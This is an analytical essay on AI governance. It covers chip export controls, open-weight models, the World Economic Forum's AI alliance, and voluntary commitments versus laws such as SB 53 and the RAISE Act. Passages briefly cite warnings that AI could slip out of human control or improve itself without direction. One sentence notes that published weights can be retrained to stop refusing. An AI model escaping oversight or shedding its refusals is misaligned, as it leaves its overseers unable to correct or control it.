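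Yet the copies are already useful. The Chinese technology company Huawei makes AI chips, called Ascend, that can run models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Running a finished model is generally easier on hardware than training a new one, so this doesn't show that Huawei can replace Nvidia for training too. But DeepSeek could still serve at least some of its customers under a total American embargo. Jurgens judges Chinese chips by whether they match the best in the world, which they don't, but they are worth having as insurance against an embargo. Few other countries could afford to develop their own.

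### Countries without a choke point

The November rule also added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, Morrison Foerster reports. Washington was not trying to hold these countries back; it cited the risk that the chips would end up in China. Qualifying buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt, subject to reporting, so they can equip a data centre in Singapore more easily than a Singaporean company can.

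Jurgens holds up Singapore as an example for others to follow because of its language model for the region. But a model that works well in Malay or Thai is valuable mainly to people in South-East Asia, and the United States loses nothing important if it falls behind in those languages. India's digital identity and payment systems, another of his examples, have the same limitation. Such assets are, as Jurgens says, "difficult to duplicate", but they give a country leverage only if foreigners would suffer without them. The firms he names at the hard-to-replace points of the chip supply chain come from five economies: the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Germany and the Netherlands. Most countries can't follow his advice to become indispensable, at least not soon.

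Countries could try to bargain as a group. García-Herrero and Dutta (2026), in *Programmable Sovereignty*, use the term "N-2 problem" for the view that every state except the United States and China must depend on one or both, and propose coordinated specialisation in response. Brookings wants Europe, Japan and South Korea to combine their strengths in robotics, memory chips and industrial data, and to promise one another public contracts so their companies have customers. But Japan's flagship industrial AI project plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, so the group would still depend on American chips. European governments also compete over who will host the computers and whose company will lead. Li's regional initiative starts with Africa, where most countries have much less to pool.

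Open-weight models offer these countries a cheaper fallback. A ministry that has downloaded Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 can keep using it whatever Washington or Beijing decides, provided it has computers to run it on. But it can't count on getting a better model. If American chip controls slow Moonshot's releases, countries that rely on free Chinese models will have to wait longer for the next version, even if they have no part in the US-China dispute.

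## Do wide access and voluntary cooperation make AI easier to govern?

Jurgens argues in his 2025 article that new technologies should offer opportunities for all, which means democratizing them. He expects this to make them easier to govern, which should make misuse "far less likely or acceptable". He doesn't mention that open-weight models are as available to criminals as to the government ministries they protect from losing access. Anyone who wants AI to be both widely available and well governed has to deal with this problem.

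In the World Economic Forum's closing press release, Jurgens calls for governance frameworks, and in the article he calls for the protection of critical infrastructure. He names no rule, regulator or penalty in either text.

A British bill illustrates how many decisions that leaves open. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would set tougher rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extend them to data centres, and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Organisations that skimp on security would face tougher fines. The government has yet to decide whether the rules should cover its own services, but it promised to review the question after an attack on its work and pensions department in which it suspects the attackers used AI tools.

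Jurgens doesn't mention trust in the article, the interview or the press release. The Forum quotes only other people under the heading "Rebuilding Trust".

Jurgens defined governance more fully in 2024 on Deloitte's podcast *AI Ignition*, where he said it "goes much beyond regulation" and covers how people design, develop and roll out a technology, and how they collect feedback on it. This definition makes his claim easier to believe, because a developer with users in fifty countries will hear about more faults than one with users in two. But feedback mostly helps developers who already want to behave well. Regulation exists largely for the others, and it's hard to see why having more users would make them obey.

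### Access to benefits and access to models

Jurgens seems to use "democratizing" to mean spreading the benefits. He told Deloitte that technologies shouldn't be only for "people that have bought the latest phone" or for the richest countries. His main example was the chilli farmers in India, who used less water and pesticide and got their crops to market faster without needing a copy of the most capable AI model. The project began with 7,000 farmers and grew to 50,000 in a second crop cycle, where early figures showed similar results. A third round for more than 200,000 was about to start.

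A company's control over its AI depends on how people get access to it. If farmers use an advice service, or a programmer uses a model through an account, the model can stay on computers that the company controls. The company can then refuse dangerous requests, close accounts or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. If the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it loses these options, because people can copy the file, run it in private and retrain it to stop refusing.

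There are still good reasons to think access helps governance, although Jurgens doesn't give them. Users find faults that developers miss, and outside researchers can study a model much more closely if they have its weights. Governments whose hospitals and farms use AI have more reason to help write rules for it, and more officials who understand it. In a press release from the World Economic Forum (2023), Nick Clegg, then at Meta, argued for developing powerful technologies "openly, not just behind-closed-doors in Silicon Valley". Meta had an interest in this view, since it published the weights of its Llama 2 model a month later, but secrecy does make it harder for outsiders to catch a company's mistakes.

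How much this scrutiny helps depends on the harm. If a farming chatbot recommends too much pesticide, some of its thousands of users will probably notice and complain, and the developer can fix it. But users who notice a danger only after a rare catastrophe are too late to prevent it, and wider access makes any disaster that a single person could cause more likely. As a made-up example, suppose that one user in ten million is both willing and able to cause a disaster with a certain model, and that users act independently. The chance of at least one disaster among N users is then 1 − (1 − 0.0000001)ᴺ, which is about 10% for a million users and over 99.99% for 100 million.

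Developers can improve these odds. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that whether someone can use an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on what safeguards its developers build and how they test them. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Amodei's company, Anthropic, has paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures can keep up. The pause will last until its filters against misuse improve.

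So a leading developer is trying to make its most capable models easier to govern by giving fewer people access to them, the opposite of what Jurgens's claim would suggest. This is one company's judgement, but it is fairly credible because the pause presumably loses the company sales. Limiting access also makes governance harder in one way, because fewer outsiders can test the new models. But customers can still use the existing models, so most of the benefits remain available.

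Jurgens's claim is therefore reasonable for services like the one in India and probably wrong for the weights of the most dangerous models. He doesn't call for companies to publish those weights. He told Deloitte that leaders who had argued over open and proprietary models had turned out to be "not so far apart", and he expected several approaches to coexist. If he only wants to spread the benefits, the evidence on misuse weakens his position much less. But then he needs another reason to expect governance to get easier, because a farmer with a useful chatbot has no influence over how other people use more powerful models.

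### How Jurgens's emphasis moved

Jurgens wrote more about the dangers of AI in 2023. In *We must come together to ensure an AI future*, Li and Jurgens (2023) listed job losses, malicious use and "misalignment with human values" (AI pursuing aims people don't share). They also mentioned fears that the technology could become uncontrollable, and concluded that these uncertainties made governance frameworks urgent. That November, Jurgens opened a World Economic Forum summit on AI governance by recalling how little even the world's top experts understood about how to "guide or even control" AI.

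By 2024 he seemed less worried. He told Deloitte that he found the fear of AI "a bit excessive", especially the fear that AI could destroy humanity. He didn't deny that risk, but he thought it had distracted people from nearer problems, such as biased training data or a medical tool that recommends the wrong dose, and he saw the preoccupation with it tapering off. His 2025 texts about Davos mention the dangers in only a few words.

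Part of this change may be due to the occasion, since an article that launches a governance body, unlike a conference review, has to explain why the world needs one. But the 2024 remarks are a stated opinion, and discussion at Davos was shifting in the same direction. According to Digital Watch's *World Economic Forum 2025 at Davos* (2025), talk of extinction had given way to talk of jobs, misinformation and cybersecurity, while AI governance was "in confusion and flux". Digital Watch advised settling which parts of AI need rules, and whether existing law on data, cybercrime and intellectual property already covers them, before writing new rules.

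At the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos, UN Secretary-General António Guterres named the unchecked expansion of AI alongside the climate crisis as a threat to humanity, PTI reported. He pointed to the UN's Global Digital Compact as a roadmap for using digital technology responsibly.

In an exchange included in the World Economic Forum's podcast, AI researchers Andrew Ng and Yoshua Bengio disagreed about when machines might surpass people at all tasks. Ng hoped for superintelligence within decades or hundreds of years, and Bengio replied that many people expect it much sooner. Bengio added that even machines with human-level abilities would have advantages, because they can learn from far more data than a person can and exchange information far faster. According to Digital Watch, he also warned in that session about losing control of AI. Jurgens's 2025 texts don't mention these warnings,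 but that isn't evidence that he disagreed with them.

Jurgens was right in 2024 that talk of existential risk was fading, but worry about controlling AI soon returned to the top of politics. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, warned that AI could soon improve itself without human direction. Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that evaluates advanced models, said current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

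### The Alliance and its critics

The Forum's main contribution to AI governance is the AI Governance Alliance, which Li and Jurgens presented in their 2023 article. It has since become the AI Global Alliance and grown from about 460 organisations in January 2025. The Forum now reports more than 600 organisations in *AI Global Alliance* and more than 500 in *About the AI Global Alliance*.

The Alliance holds meetings and publishes guidance. In January 2024 it released three papers, on governing generative AI, getting value from it, and developing it responsibly. The World Economic Forum (2024) listed "equitable distribution and enhanced access" among the Alliance's goals. In 2025 the Alliance published a playbook for responsible innovation and a report on evaluating and governing AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Judging by their titles, most of the seven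 reports it lists for the first half of 2026 are about adopting AI, reorganising companies around it, or national strategy. The World Economic Forum's *Initiatives* lists seven workstreams, including one on governance and regulation and another on responsible development of advanced systems.

Such guidance can still be useful. In its description of a Davos 2025 session, reproduced in the Observer Research Foundation's *Can “AI” Serve All?*, the Forum blames fragmented rules and a lack of global coordination for slowing responsible innovation. Li likewise called for "regulatory interoperability", or national rules that work together. If regulators in Brussels and Singapore use the same definitions and tests, a company can show both the same evidence. But agreeing on a test doesn't oblige anyone to run it, and the Forum mentions no penalty for members that ignore the Alliance's advice.

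Critics of such bodies object to who runs them. Harris Gleckman, a former UN official, argues in *Multistakeholder Governance and Democracy* (2018) that the convener largely decides who counts as a stakeholder, and that the participants' responsibilities to the public remain unclear. The Alliance is open to this criticism. The Forum's press release for its launch carried supporting statements from executives at Microsoft, Google, Meta and IBM, but none from a government or a civil society group. According to the Technical University of Munich, the Forum led the Alliance together with IBM and Accenture as "knowledge partners", and both companies sell AI services. Their advice may be good, but voters can't remove them, and they have an obvious interest in rules they find acceptable.

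The usual reply is that governments can't do the job alone. Li and Jurgens called the efforts of the UN, the OECD, the G7 and others promising but insufficient, because generative AI was developing too fast and reaching too far. Gan Kim Yong, Singapore's trade minister at the time, told the 2023 summit that technology has moved on by the time a government issues its rules. Singapore had therefore released AI Verify, a tool that lets companies test their own systems and show the results.

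The reply is right that the companies know their systems best, but that is a less convincing reason for letting them help run the governance body. A government can hire its own experts, as Britain did for its AI Security Institute, which now offers to help other countries. But the institute can only evaluate an unreleased model if the developer gives it access, either voluntarily or because the law requires it.

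The Forum also needs people to trust it as a convener, because it can't compel anyone and has little influence beyond its reputation. Its co-chair, Larry Fink, admitted in January 2026 that "the world now places far less trust in us", according to Digital Watch's *Welcoming Remarks and Special Address* (2026). He said that many of the people most affected by the discussions in Davos would never attend, and promised more transparency and a wider range of voices. Brende has since left the presidency, which makes these promises harder to keep, and CNA reported that the Forum had offered its top job to Christine Lagarde.

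### From promises to laws

Cooperation can coexist with law. Li and Jurgens wanted the Alliance to work with policymakers on "regulatory measures" for generative AI as well as on ethical frameworks. The important question is how much cooperation can achieve without legal backing.

Competition is the main obstacle to voluntary cooperation. A company that holds back a model for safety reasons can lose customers to rivals that don't. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warns of a "race to the bottom" driven by commercial incentives. He also believes in a race to the top, where good practices spread because they attract staff and customers. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in it.

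Yet Amodei no longer thinks this is enough. He proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the overall pace of development. His critics have accused him of regulatory capture, in which a large company shapes the rules to suit itself. It's a fair worry, because Anthropic can afford auditors more easily than a start-up can. But his argument also counts against his own company's voluntary measures. Anthropic imposed the pause on itself, so it can end the pause whenever it likes, and its competitors don't have to join.

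Governments have also struggled to reach voluntary agreement. Less than three weeks after Davos 2025, France hosted an AI summit in Paris that ended with a declaration in favour of inclusive and sustainable AI. About 60 countries and international bodies signed it, including China and India. The United States and Britain refused, although it was not binding. The US vice-president, JD Vance, warned the summit against excessive regulation. The British government complained that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security. A declaration that satisfied both governments would be difficult to write.

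American states have gone further by passing laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the act covers developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, and the fine for a first violation can reach $1 million. That's less than 0.2% of any covered company's annual revenue, so the fine alone won't deter many of them. The duty to publish may matter more, because journalists, investors and courts can compare what a company does with what it promised.

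These laws also give defenders of voluntary cooperation a good argument. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks before any state required one, so legislators could build on existing practice. Companies are often the first to work out sensible precautions, and the law then stops them from quietly dropping those precautions when they become expensive.

Burnham wants to extend some of this internationally. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027, and he hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" there. It has four guardrails:

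- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

This is more specific than anything in Jurgens's texts, since it calls for incident reports and outside checks. The last guardrail also limits who should have access, which Jurgens leaves open. Burnham also differs from Jurgens on who should lead, saying that elected governments must shape AI's future. For now, though, he is only asking companies to be transparent and offering them the AI Security Institute's help with evaluation. The institute is to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, but the Prime Minister's Office doesn't say what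 would happen to a country or company that broke them.

Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) points out that the Compact will need American and Chinese support. China signed the Paris declaration and the United States didn't, so the United States may be harder to persuade. Britain has decided to seek an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This could spare companies from adapting to British rules and then to international ones soon after, but if the talks drag on, Britain will have no agreement or dedicated AI law in the meantime.
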